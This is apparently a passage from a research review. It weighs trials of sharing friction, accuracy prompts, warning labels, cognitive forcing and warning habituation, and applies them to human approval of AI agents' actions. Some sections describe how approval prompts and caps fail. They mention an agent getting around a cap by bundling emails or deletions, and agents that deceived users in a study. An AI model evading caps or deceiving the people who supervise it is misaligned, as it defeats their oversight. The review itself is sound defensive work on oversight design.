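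But Twitter showed the ads to only about 60 percent of the people assigned to see them. If the ads had no effect on the other 40 percent, the effect on those who saw them was roughly 3.7 percent divided by 0.6. Lin and colleagues put it at 6.3 percent. The often-quoted range of 3.7 to 6.3 percent therefore runs from the estimated effect on everyone assigned to see the ads to the estimated effect on those who saw them.

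The number of other retweets hardly changed, which again suggests that people became more selective. But the proportion of each user's tweets that were low quality did not fall significantly, so the evidence for better discernment is less clear than the fall in the count suggests.

The fourth trial targeted 81,290 people who had shared low-quality links in the past but not recently, and found no effect. Pooling all four trials gives a reduction of about 0.8 percent, which could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues argue that pooling them makes little sense, because a prompt cannot stop people from sharing something they weren't going to share anyway. The Facebook results support this argument. But a platform that showed the prompts to everyone should expect an average effect much closer to 0.8 percent than to 6.3 percent.

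### Why surveys show larger effects

Survey experiments typically find that accuracy prompts reduce intentions to share false headlines by 9 or 10 percent. The field trials found reductions of 2.6 to 6.3 percent among the people most likely to share misinformation, and the effect on Facebook was detectable for only an hour.

Much of the gap may come from how the prompts are delivered and how sharing is measured. Everyone in a survey gets the prompt, whereas people on social media can scroll past an ad without noticing it. Survey researchers also know which headlines are false, because they chose them. On Twitter, researchers had to rely on ratings of whole websites, and low-quality sites also publish accurate stories.

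As an invented example, suppose a prompt reduces false sharing by 10 percent among people who take it in, as in the surveys. If 60 percent of the people assigned to the prompt take it in, the average reduction is 6 percent. If a third of the posts that researchers count as misinformation are also accurate, and the prompt does not affect those, the measured reduction is 4 percent. This is close to the result on Twitter, but a weaker prompt that more people took in could give the same number, so the trials cannot show that the survey figure is right.

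Lin and colleagues mention another way the trials could understate the effect. When a person who has seen the prompt decides not to share a post, their followers in the control group are less likely to see and share it. Sharing then falls in both groups, which shrinks the difference between them.

Other explanations are less favourable to the prompts. People may be poor at predicting what they would share, or may give the answer they think researchers want. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, also point out that a prompt can change what someone shares only if several conditions hold. The person must have paid attention to the prompt, come across a false post before the prompt's effect wears off, and be about to share that post without being strongly motivated to. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite research suggesting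 that most people who share misinformation do it out of partisanship or habit, which would leave few people whom a reminder could influence.

Their own trial shows how hard it is to measure such small effects. They advertised a 30-second video about emotional manipulation to Twitter users from a pool of 967,640, and found no meaningful change in what people posted. Because of how Twitter matched ads to users, probably only about 7.5 percent of the people they targeted saw the video, so the trial is weak evidence about whether the video works. When the researchers compared sharing over periods from one hour to several days, the effect was statistically significant for some periods but not others, and different methods of analysis gave effects in opposite directions. They warn against choosing a period without a good reason to expect the effect to last that long.

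This is a reason for caution about the 60-minute window in the Facebook result, although an hour is a sensible guess at how long one visit lasts. The Twitter result is less vulnerable to this problem because Lin and colleagues counted retweets on every day of each campaign.

Surveys also show people more false content than social media does. Half of the headlines in a typical experiment are false, which might by itself put participants on their guard. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* finds that a reminder still helps when false posts are rare. But the researchers deliberately made their reminder stronger than usual. Participants read that spreading misinformation is widely considered wrong, that more than 80 percent of American adults think it very important to share only accurate content, and that they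 should consider the accuracy of the next headline.

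## Which works best: an extra click, a reminder or a specific warning?

Most experiments on sharing test one kind of friction at a time, so comparing their results means comparing different headlines and people. In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (2023), Guriev, Henry and colleagues tested several kinds on the same four tweets during the 2022 US midterm campaign. They randomly divided 3,501 American Twitter users, recruited through a paid survey platform, into five groups.

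### One choice among four tweets

Everyone saw four tweets in random order. The two true ones said that Americans could now apply for student debt relief and that Florida schools had to provide bathrooms separated by biological sex. The two false ones said that President Biden was adding more tax agents than the country had detectives and that the Supreme Court had voted to ban condoms. Participants could then pick one tweet, or none, to share on their own Twitter account.

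The groups differed in what came before that choice:

- The control group went straight to it.
- The extra-click group read, on the screen where they chose, that they would have to confirm their choice on another screen.
- The reminder group first saw a message asking them to think carefully, because a lot of false news circulates on social media.
- The fact-check group learned that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had checked some of the tweets. They could open its verdicts on the two false ones or skip them.
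- The assessment group first estimated how likely each tweet was to be true and which party it favoured, with small payments for accurate answers. The other groups answered the same questions after choosing.

In the table, the rates for the four treated groups are the control group's rates plus the estimated effects, which adjust for participants' backgrounds.

| Group | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | True minus false | False tweets as a share of all sharing |
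|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.0% | 29.7% | 1.7 points | 49% |
| Extra click | 24.4% | 30.2% | 5.8 points | 45% |
| Reminder | 16.5% | 37.8% | 21.3 points | 30% |
| Offered fact-check | 14.4% | 21.9% | 7.5 points | 40% |
| Assessment first | 13.9% | 28.0% | 14.1 points | 33% |

The reminder, the fact-check and the assessment reduced false sharing by 11.5, 13.6 and 14.1 points, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. But the reminder raised true sharing by 8.1 points, while the fact-check lowered it by 7.8. The assessment and the extra click had no detectable effect on true sharing. The reminder therefore produced the widest gap between true and false sharing. It clearly beat the extra click and the fact-check, but its lead over the assessment may be due to chance, because the assessment group had only 353 people.

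The extra click reduced false sharing by 3.6 points, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial probably understates the effect of an extra click, because the researchers counted the choice people made on the first screen, when they knew another click was coming but had not yet reached it. Actual clicks put off many more people. In the control group, 57.7 percent chose a tweet, 13.9 percent went on to press a copy of Twitter's retweet button, and 11.3 percent retweeted it. In an earlier Facebook experiment, *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022) found that each additional click substantially reduced the sharing of false statements, but it did not test true ones.

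### Swapping a false tweet for a true one

Lemoli, in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth (Guriev, Henry, Marquis, and Zhuravskaya) Comments*, suggests a possible reason why a reminder about false news would make people share more true news. The reminder may have shifted people from sharing a false tweet to sharing a true one. Participants could share only one of four tweets, so anyone who gave up a false tweet could share either a true one or nothing.

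Out of every 100 people in the control group, about 28 shared a false tweet, 30 a true one and 42 nothing. With the reminder, the numbers were roughly 16, 38 and 46. The simplest explanation is that the reminder stopped 12 people from sharing a false tweet, and that 8 of them shared a true one instead and 4 shared nothing. The trial cannot confirm this, because different people were in each group.

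On a real feed people can share as many posts as they like, so deciding not to share a false one does not make room for a true one. If everyone who switched from a false post to a true one had shared nothing instead, the reminder would have widened the gap by 11.5 points rather than 19.6. Some people in the assessment group may have switched in the same way, even though the group's sharing of true posts barely changed. Approval prompts are similar to a real feed, since denying one command does not usually lead the reviewer to approve a different one.

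### Why changed beliefs mattered so little

Guriev and colleagues built a model of the decision to work out why the treatments had such different effects. In the model, people share political news to look well informed, to persuade others and to show which side they are on. The appeal of sharing a particular tweet is then

appeal = a₀ + a₁ × truth + a₂ × fit + a₃ × truth × fit

Here *truth* is the person's estimate of the chance that the tweet is true, *fit* is how well it matches their politics, and a₀ covers everything else about it, such as how sensational it is. People choose between tweets based on their appeal, and decide whether to share at all by weighing that appeal against the drawbacks of sharing.

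A treatment can affect sharing in three ways. It can change people's beliefs about whether a tweet is true, make them give more weight to truth (a larger a₁), or make sharing harder, which reduces sharing of true and false tweets alike. The researchers interpret the greater weight on truth as a sign that people are thinking more about their reputation. Each cell below gives the researchers' estimate of how much one of these effects changed sharing, in percentage points, first for false tweets and then for true ones.

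| Group | Changed beliefs | Salience of reputation | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra click | 0.0 / −0.4 | −0.9 / +4.1 | −2.9 / −3.7 |
| Reminder | −1.2 / +0.7 | −7.6 / +11.3 | −2.7 / −4.4 |
| Offered fact-check | −1.2 / +0.6 | −1.8 / +6.0 | −10.5 / −14.6 |
| Assessment first | −0.7 / +0.1 | −5.6 / +7.9 | −7.5 / −10.6 |

Beliefs contributed little because they hardly changed. People in the control group already gave the false tweets an average 39 percent chance of being true, against 78 percent for the true ones. The fact-check lowered the figure for false tweets by only 6 percentage points. With the control group's weights, a drop of that size reduces the odds of choosing a politically neutral tweet by about 6 percent.

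The reminder, by contrast, roughly doubled the weight people put on truth, from 1.04 to 2.14. Suppose someone is choosing between two politically neutral tweets that are alike except that the person thinks one is 78 percent likely to be true and the other 39 percent. The reminder raises the odds of picking the more believable one from about 1.5 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. This fits Pennycook and Rand's inattention account, in which a reminder gets people to act on doubts they already have.

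A fact-check calling a tweet false lowered belief in it by a surprisingly small 6 points, partly because participants opened only about half of the fact-checks they were offered. If the unopened ones had no effect, each opened one lowered belief by about 13 points on average, which is still modest. Some people who opened them may have already disbelieved the tweet, and others may not have trusted PolitiFact. Making everyone read the fact-check might not have helped much, since Henry and colleagues found that fact-checks reduced sharing of false claims by about 45 percent whether people had to see them or could choose to.

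The fact-check offered specific information, but according to the model it reduced sharing mainly by adding friction, much as a tiresome extra step would. Before adjusting for participants' backgrounds, friction accounts for 10.5 of the 13.4 points by which the fact-check reduced the sharing of false content. Friction also explains why people shared less true content.

The labels on these routes are questionable because nobody measured reputation or effort directly. "Salience of reputation" is the extra weight people gave to their own estimate of whether a tweet was true, which could have increased just because they were thinking about accuracy. "Cost" is the part of the drop in sharing that the tweets' appeal does not explain, so it could include annoyance or a feeling that the researchers disapproved of sharing.

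### Stating whether a headline is true, and why

In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed people up to ten headlines, one at a time, and asked whether they would share each one. Nobody had to give up one headline to share another. The randomised experiment included 1,668 online workers, after the researchers discarded about a quarter of the responses as spam. One group only decided whether to share. A second first marked each headline as accurate or inaccurate and said how confident they were. A third also wrote down their reasons, and a fourth also ticked reasons from a checklist, such as having heard the claim from a trusted source.

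Marking accuracy reduced intentions to share false headlines by 37 percent and true ones by 18 percent. Writing reasons reduced them by a further 27 and 14 percent, for a combined reduction of about 54 and 29 percent. The checklist reduced them by a further 17 and 18 percent, so it made people share less without making them more selective.

Whether the first two steps improved judgement depends on the measure. In percentage points, neither step reduced false sharing by significantly more than true sharing. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue for using the ratio of the two rates instead. In their example, a person shares 20 percent of the true posts they see and 10 percent of the false ones, and friction lowers both rates by 5 points. The gap is still 10 points, but if the person sees equal numbers of true and false posts, false posts fall from a third of what they share to a quarter. Because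 people see what others share, small improvements in the ratio could add up as posts pass from person to person.

The ratio matters to people reading the feed, but it can improve just because the sharer becomes stricter. The same is true of approvals. If the reviewer with a d' of 1.28 becomes stricter, lowering c to 0, the rate of allowing harmful actions falls from 0.56 to 0.35 times the rate for harmless ones, even though the reviewer is no better at telling them apart. In the Guriev trial, the gap and the share of false tweets rank the five groups in the same order.

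Asking people to assess accuracy reduced true sharing more in this experiment than in the Guriev trial, where the estimated fall was only about 6 percent of the control group's rate. The difference may be because some people in the Guriev trial swapped a false tweet for a true one, although the payments for accuracy may also have helped. Fazio's experiment complicates this explanation because her participants explained their view of each headline separately, as Jahanbakhsh's did, but were no less willing to share the true ones.

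### Warnings that companies attach to posts

Participants in the Guriev trial could choose whether to view the fact-checks, and the offer did not reveal the verdict. Social media companies have used more direct warnings, but most of their published figures are counts without a randomised comparison.

From 27 October to 11 November 2020, Twitter labelled about 300,000 tweets about the US election as disputed and potentially misleading. People who tried to share one saw a prompt warning them that it might be misleading. MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) reports that Twitter saw 29 percent fewer quote tweets of labelled posts and attributed the drop to the prompt. But Twitter's statement, as reproduced by The Independent, called the figure an estimate and said the fall was "due in part" to the prompt. The figure is Twitter's own and covers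 only quote tweets. Twitter also restricted replies and retweets for 456 of the labelled tweets and stopped recommending them, which would have reduced sharing even if nobody had read the warning.

When people start to share a post that fact-checkers have rated, Meta shows them a warning. Meta reported to the EU that in the second half of 2024, 47 percent of people on Facebook and 46 percent on Instagram who started to share such a post did not finish. The Facebook figure was 37 percent in the first half of 2023, according to the European Commission. The warning-label section of Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) gives no newer figure.

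These are also company counts, and they don't show how many people would have stopped anyway, perhaps because they tapped "share" by accident or changed their minds while writing a comment. A randomised test on Facebook suggests another problem. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) describes a notice that appeared when people tried to share a link about COVID-19. It pointed them to Facebook's information page on the disease and gave basic facts about the website behind the link, but did not call the link false. People cancelled 45.8 percent of these shares. They pressed "Go back" in only 4.5 percent of cases, and otherwise clicked outside the box. Meta later reported a similar cancellation rate for posts that fact-checkers had rated. The two rates come from different years and populations, but they suggest that an interruption can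 stop nearly half of shares without any warning that the post is false.

The randomised comparison gives better evidence of what the COVID-19 notice achieved. The group with the notice had 12.9 percent fewer views of health links that fact-checkers had confirmed as misinformation, and 1.5 percent fewer views of all health links. People may not have been choosing more carefully, however, because the notice appeared only on COVID-19 links. If these made up a larger share of the misinformation than of all health links, views of misinformation would fall further even if people cancelled shares at random. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues also counted what participants saw in their own feeds, not what their followers saw, although a cancelled share affects followers most.

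TikTok put a warning label on videos that fact-checkers had been unable to verify, and asked anyone who tried to share one to choose between "cancel" and "share anyway". In the company's test, viewers shared these videos at a 24 percent lower rate and liked them 7 percent less, according to Hernandez, a product manager at TikTok. Irrational Labs, which helped design the warning, reports in *TikTok* that the 24 percent is relative to a control group. That makes it stronger evidence than Twitter's or Meta's figures, though neither Hernandez nor Irrational Labs describes how TikTok assigned people to groups. The sharing prompt did not appear when people tapped "like", so the fall in likes suggests that the label also had an effect. Some unverified videos are true, so the fall in shares does not show how much less false content people shared.

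### Reconsidering an offensive reply

The largest randomised test of a warning about a specific item dealt with rudeness rather than truth. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) studied 219,052 Twitter users who had written a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive, over six weeks in early 2021. When people in the treatment group tried to send such a reply, Twitter showed it to them again and let them send, edit or delete it. The control group's replies went out as usual.

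Before the trial, human raters reviewed a sample of the replies the algorithm had flagged and judged 95 percent of them toxic. Unlike Twitter's comment box, the prompt could therefore interrupt offensive replies without delaying many ordinary ones.

The treatment group sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies, 5.8 per person instead of 6.2. The prompt did not reduce their total number of replies. The effect was small partly because many offensive replies did not trigger a prompt. Twitter showed each person at most two prompts a day, and during the trial people in the control group each wrote only about two replies that qualified for one, a third of their offensive replies.

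People who saw the prompt sent 69 percent of the replies as written, cancelled 9 percent and revised 22 percent. Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 revised replies with the originals and found that 37 were less offensive, 60 were just as offensive and 3 were worse. In 23 cases nothing of substance had changed, and in 18 the person had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. Out of every 100 prompts, about 9 led to a cancelled reply and 8 to a milder one, so the option to edit produced nearly half of the improvement even though most edits did not help. The main result may slightly overstate the change, because the algorithm that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies and may have missed disguised swear words.

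The prompt also seems to have affected what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3 percent fewer people in the treatment group wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9 percent fewer wrote at least five. These figures count replies as they stood before any prompt appeared, so they suggest that some people had begun to hold back without one.

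## How far does the sharing evidence apply to people supervising AI?

Sharing a post and approving an AI agent's action differ in who comes up with the idea and in several other ways that could change how friction works.

| | Sharing a post | Approving an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| What the person knows | Usually understands the claim, and may already doubt it | May not understand the command or know what led up to it |
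| What they want | To inform, persuade, amuse or show which side they are on | To get the task finished |
| Who sees the choice | Friends, followers or a group | Usually nobody, unless an employer keeps a log |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly readers and the people the post is about | The user, their employer or its customers |
| How rare bad items are | Half of the items in a typical survey, far fewer on most real feeds | Probably rare in ordinary use |
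| Whether they can undo it | They can delete the post, but not copies or the impression it made | They can often restore an edited file, but rarely a payment or a sent message |
| How often the question comes | When the person wants to share | Whenever the agent asks, possibly many times in one task |

Some of these differences make approval prompts more likely to work. A programmer whose own files are at risk has more reason to avoid a mistake than someone forwarding a rumour, and political loyalty gives the programmer no reason to approve a harmful action.

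The number of requests makes it harder for people supervising AI to review each one carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, only 47.7 percent of survey respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully. One participant said it was impossible to go through them all.

The proportion of bad items also matters, because the same change in behaviour can be worthwhile in one setting and not in the other. Suppose a reminder raises people's rejection rate by 10 percentage points for bad items and 1 point for good ones. In a survey with 500 false and 500 true headlines, it stops people from sharing 50 false headlines and 5 true ones. Among 1,000 agent actions, 10 of them harmful, it stops one harmful action and about ten harmless ones.

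### Missing attention and missing knowledge

On the inattention account, a reminder supplies only the attention, and the person has to supply the judgement. A reviewer who denies a harmful action for a good reason has to look at the request and also see what is wrong with it, so roughly

catch rate = share of harmful requests examined × share of those recognised as harmful

In a hypothetical example, a programmer examines a fifth of all requests and recognises half of the harmful ones they examine, so they catch 10 percent of harmful requests. A reminder that doubles how many they examine raises this to 20 percent. A colleague who cannot read code also examines a fifth of requests but recognises only one in twenty of the harmful ones they examine. The same reminder raises their catch rate from 1 percent to 2 percent, and even if they examined every request, they would catch only 5 percent.

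The sharing results should therefore apply best when reviewers understand the command and its danger is visible in the approval prompt. For example, even an expert who reads `npm test` carefully cannot tell from the command alone that someone has edited the test script.

One objection is that people can notice when they don't understand something. A reminder might lead the colleague to deny whatever looks unfamiliar, which would make them stricter but no better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. Looking for an explanation would help more. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a keyboard shortcut that explains a command and its risk before the programmer answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations reduce reliance on wrong AI answers when they make those answers much easier to check. A prompt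 could also show how a request fits with the agent's earlier actions, an approach that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested on 80 people.

Another objection is that people who stop paying attention to the work can also stop understanding it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who automatically accepted a coding agent's changes understood the code less well than people who reviewed each file. Participants chose how to review, so those with a weaker grasp of the code may have been more likely to accept changes automatically. But if skipping reviews does erode understanding, a reminder late in a project will help less than one at the start.

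Knowledge may also protect people less than the formula suggests. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied people using agents that deceived them. Only 8.6 percent noticed a risk in the basic test, and people with advanced technical expertise did no better than others. One participant missed the alerts while concentrating on the task, and a reminder might prevent this kind of failure.

The sharing evidence is harder to apply to radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Many went along with the AI even though they were presumably looking at the images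 and had the training to read them, so telling them to pay attention might not have helped.

### Reputation

In Guriev and colleagues' model, most of the drop in false sharing after a reminder comes from people thinking about their reputation. If the model is right, a reminder should do less at an approval prompt than on social media, because usually nobody else sees a programmer press "yes".

But the reminder may have worked by drawing people's attention to accuracy, which doesn't require an audience. Employers can also create an audience by logging approvals or having colleagues review what the agent did. The effect on discernment is hard to predict. Reviewers who expect blame for damage may deny too many requests, while those whose managers mostly notice missed deadlines may approve too many.

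### Caps

A cap should carry over to supervising AI better than a reminder, because it works without anyone's attention and doesn't require the user to understand what the agent is doing. Setting it in advance also leaves fewer decisions to make later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities needed to oversee it, and recommends fixed limits on what an agent may do without approval, to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement.

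The main objection is that forwarding limits target a harm that grows with each copy. An agent can delete a database with one command, and a cap on the number of commands would not prevent that. Caps suit emails, payments and other actions whose damage adds up.

An agent may also get around a cap, as some WhatsApp users did. It could send one email to a thousand people or put a hundred deletions in a single script. A useful cap would have to count recipients, money or deleted files, and run in software the agent cannot change. If the user can lift the cap by answering a prompt, the protection again depends on the user's attention and knowledge.

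### Making people think before they see the AI's answer

Experiments on AI advice resemble approval prompts more closely than sharing experiments do, because participants judge something an AI has proposed. Researchers call it over-reliance when someone follows wrong advice from an AI. One remedy is cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement to make the person think it through. The idea came from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

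Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. The forcing designs made others click to see the suggestion, choose an answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

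| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled correct answers on questions the AI got wrong, but people still did much worse on them than people without AI. It made no clear difference to overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 percent. Some people probably rejected good advice, which is like wrongly denying an agent's request.

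If we count agreement with the AI as approval, a rough estimate of discernment rises from 8 points (72 minus 64) to 19 (67 minus 48). People seem to have become both stricter and somewhat better at telling good advice from bad.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The drop in liking and trust came from people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. These people also gained the most from forcing, which raised the share who got both choices right when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 percent. Among other participants, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could have been chance.

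All three designs gave people time with the photograph before the suggestion appeared, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. But when an approval prompt delays its "yes" button, the agent's proposal is already on the screen. The programmer may not have thought about which command to run, and so may have no answer of their own to compare with the agent's. A closer equivalent would be to ask the programmer, before the agent starts, which files it should need to change.

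### A second click before a language model's answer

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested friction that appeared only where people seemed not to need help. 100 Americans answered multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could click a button to see a language model's answer. In the friction group, people who had beaten the model's average on a topic in a short quiz had to click a second button to see the answer, beside a message comparing their score with the model's.

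People in the friction group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy was similar to the other group's. They scored 46 percent on foreign policy, against 40 percent in the other group, and 66 percent on mathematics, against 67 percent. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The second click came with a message about who was more likely to be right, so any effect could come from the extra effort, the message, or both.

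The friction group also looked at the model's answers less often on biology questions, which had no second button for either group. The model was right about 90 percent of the time on biology, while both groups scored 67 percent. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who read that the model was weak at mathematics assumed it was weak elsewhere, or became more confident in themselves.

Approval prompts could have the same side effect. If an agent shows warnings before some commands, its user may become more suspicious of the rest. The user might instead assume that any command without a warning is safe.

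Both experiments used AI that was wrong far more often than current systems would be on such questions. Buçinca and colleagues set the error rate themselves. Collins and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and made it worse on two topics. People who rarely see a wrong answer have less reason to keep checking.

### Newer trials

Later results on forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in a study of 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. When people were finding the shortest path through a network or correcting text, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations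 worked better, apparently because people needed the information more than the effort.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to approving an agent's work. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's step-by-step plans for writing tasks and the drafts it produced. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step failed, and a third did both. The control group just clicked "Proceed".

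People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who imagined a step failing, but none of the three groups differed significantly from the control group. After adjusting for differences between participants, Ghosh and colleagues found that the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than the plain button. The trial therefore gives little reason to expect such questions to improve approvals. Participants rated the combined prompt as the most helpful, but it did not clearly reduce over-reliance either.

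*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from Google DeepMind and several universities that separated the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. The 398 participants wrote a short essay and then, without AI help, looked for errors in AI-written passages on the same subject. One group could have an AI write text only after their own draft contained a position and a supporting argument. Another got access after the same delays, whatever they had written. The rest had either a chatbot from the start or no AI.

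All four groups judged the passages about equally well, with 62 to 66 percent correct. The group that had to write first finished checking in 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 20.3 for the group with matched delays and 22.2 for the group with immediate access. Thinking first seems to have made checking faster without helping people catch more errors. The comparison with matched delays is less reliable, because Su and colleagues recruited that group later and a software fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting access.

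The delay often did not get people to think. Of the 60 people who got access when their timer ran out, 38 had not written a position and a supporting argument, including 16 who had written nothing.

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six kinds of friction on 24 people, including a chatbot whose answers were readable only while the user held down four keys at once. All six increased workload and the time people took, and people sometimes focused on meeting the requirement instead of doing the task. An approval prompt that makes someone type "DELETE" could have the same problem, since a person can copy the word without checking which folder the agent is about to remove.

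## What happens when people see the same prompt many times?

Someone who has to type "DELETE" may stop to check the folder the first time, but by the fortieth they probably type it automatically. There are at least four reasons for this. People stop noticing familiar things. They carry over habits from similar-looking prompts. They may have learned, correctly, that a warning is nearly always a false alarm. And people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. Most of the evidence comes from browser warnings, hospital alerts and visual search, and much of it predates AI agents.

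### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that repeats without consequence. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured it on students' own phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had built but described as independent. A warning before each installation listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

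One group saw a warning that always looked the same. These students rejected 87 percent of risky apps at the start and 55 percent at the end. The other group saw a warning that kept changing among 16 versions, half of them animated. Their rejection rate also started at 87 percent but fell only to 76 percent.

The 102 students each saw an average of about 71 warnings, or fewer than five a day. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7 percent if the warning always looked the same and 1.2 percent if its appearance changed. An agent that asks for approval before every command could show 71 prompts in a day, though people may habituate differently to prompts that close together.

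The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the safe ones. But nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so some students may have decided that the warnings didn't signal real danger. Vance and colleagues reply that the same was true in both groups, so it cannot explain why the changing warning worked better. It could still explain part of the decline in each group. The researchers also analysed only the risky apps, so the results show that students rejected fewer of those over time, but not whether they also rejected fewer safe ones.

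In a second experiment, 15 people had their brains scanned on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw each of 40 security warnings four times a day and rated how serious it was. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell as warnings repeated within a day. The average number of times people's eyes came to rest on an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Both measures declined less for warnings that changed their appearance. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), an earlier scanning study by the same group, found a sharp drop in brain activity the second time people saw a warning.

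Attention partly recovered overnight. In the phone experiment, students were also more likely to reject a risky app after a break of at least a day, but the recovery was too small to offset the overall decline.

### Habits from similar prompts

People can also be habituated to a warning they have never seen before. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), asked 600 online workers to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box reported their score, and they had to click "continue". Some participants saw a security warning after the first picture, before any of these boxes, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 boxes.

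The warning that looked most like the score box was a permission request. About 25 percent of people allowed it when it came first, and 46 percent did when it came after the 14 boxes. For the next most similar warning, about installing a browser add-on, the figure rose from 25 to 39 percent, which is weaker evidence. Two messages that looked quite different from the score box, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, showed no clear change.

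Participants might just have been getting tired or bored. To check, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People responded to the duck no faster after 14 boxes than after none, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the result. The four messages also differed in what they asked for, not just in how they looked, which is a harder problem. People may be more cautious about saving a program than about granting a permission, however the box looks.

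A later paper with the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), supports the explanation based on similarity. It reports two field experiments and a brain imaging study in which habituation spread from routine notifications to security warnings. Making the warnings look different, or making people respond to them differently, reduced the spread.

The habit of accepting prompts without reading them can come from other companies' software. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice sound voluntary reduced acceptance. The researchers suggest that people had learned to click without reading from years of licence agreements they had to accept to use a program.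 This is an inference, because the study did not measure how many agreements each person had seen.

If an agent shows the same approval prompt for running tests and deleting a database, its user will have approved many harmless requests before a dangerous one arrives.

### Warnings that are usually false

Ignoring a warning can also be a sensible decision. Suppose one warning in 1,000 is real, and each takes 30 seconds to check. Someone who checks every warning spends over eight hours for each real threat they find, even if they never miss one. If repairing the damage would take less time than that, they are better off ignoring the warnings.

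*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often people ignored each type of warning and continued to the website.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Website may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Website may be a scam (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

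The first two types of warning were almost always correct. A failed check on a secure connection could mean that an attacker was intercepting it, but often meant that the website's owner had set up the server badly. In both browsers, people were much more likely to ignore this warning than the other two. We would expect this if they had learned which warnings to trust, but the warnings also differed in wording and in the threat they described.

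Chrome users also ignored warnings about the most common type of connection error more often and more quickly than warnings about other types. These warnings made up 56 percent of the total, and people continued past 82 percent of them, compared with 57 percent of warnings about expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of fatigue, but they could not tell which warnings were false, so people may have had good reasons to ignore the common ones.

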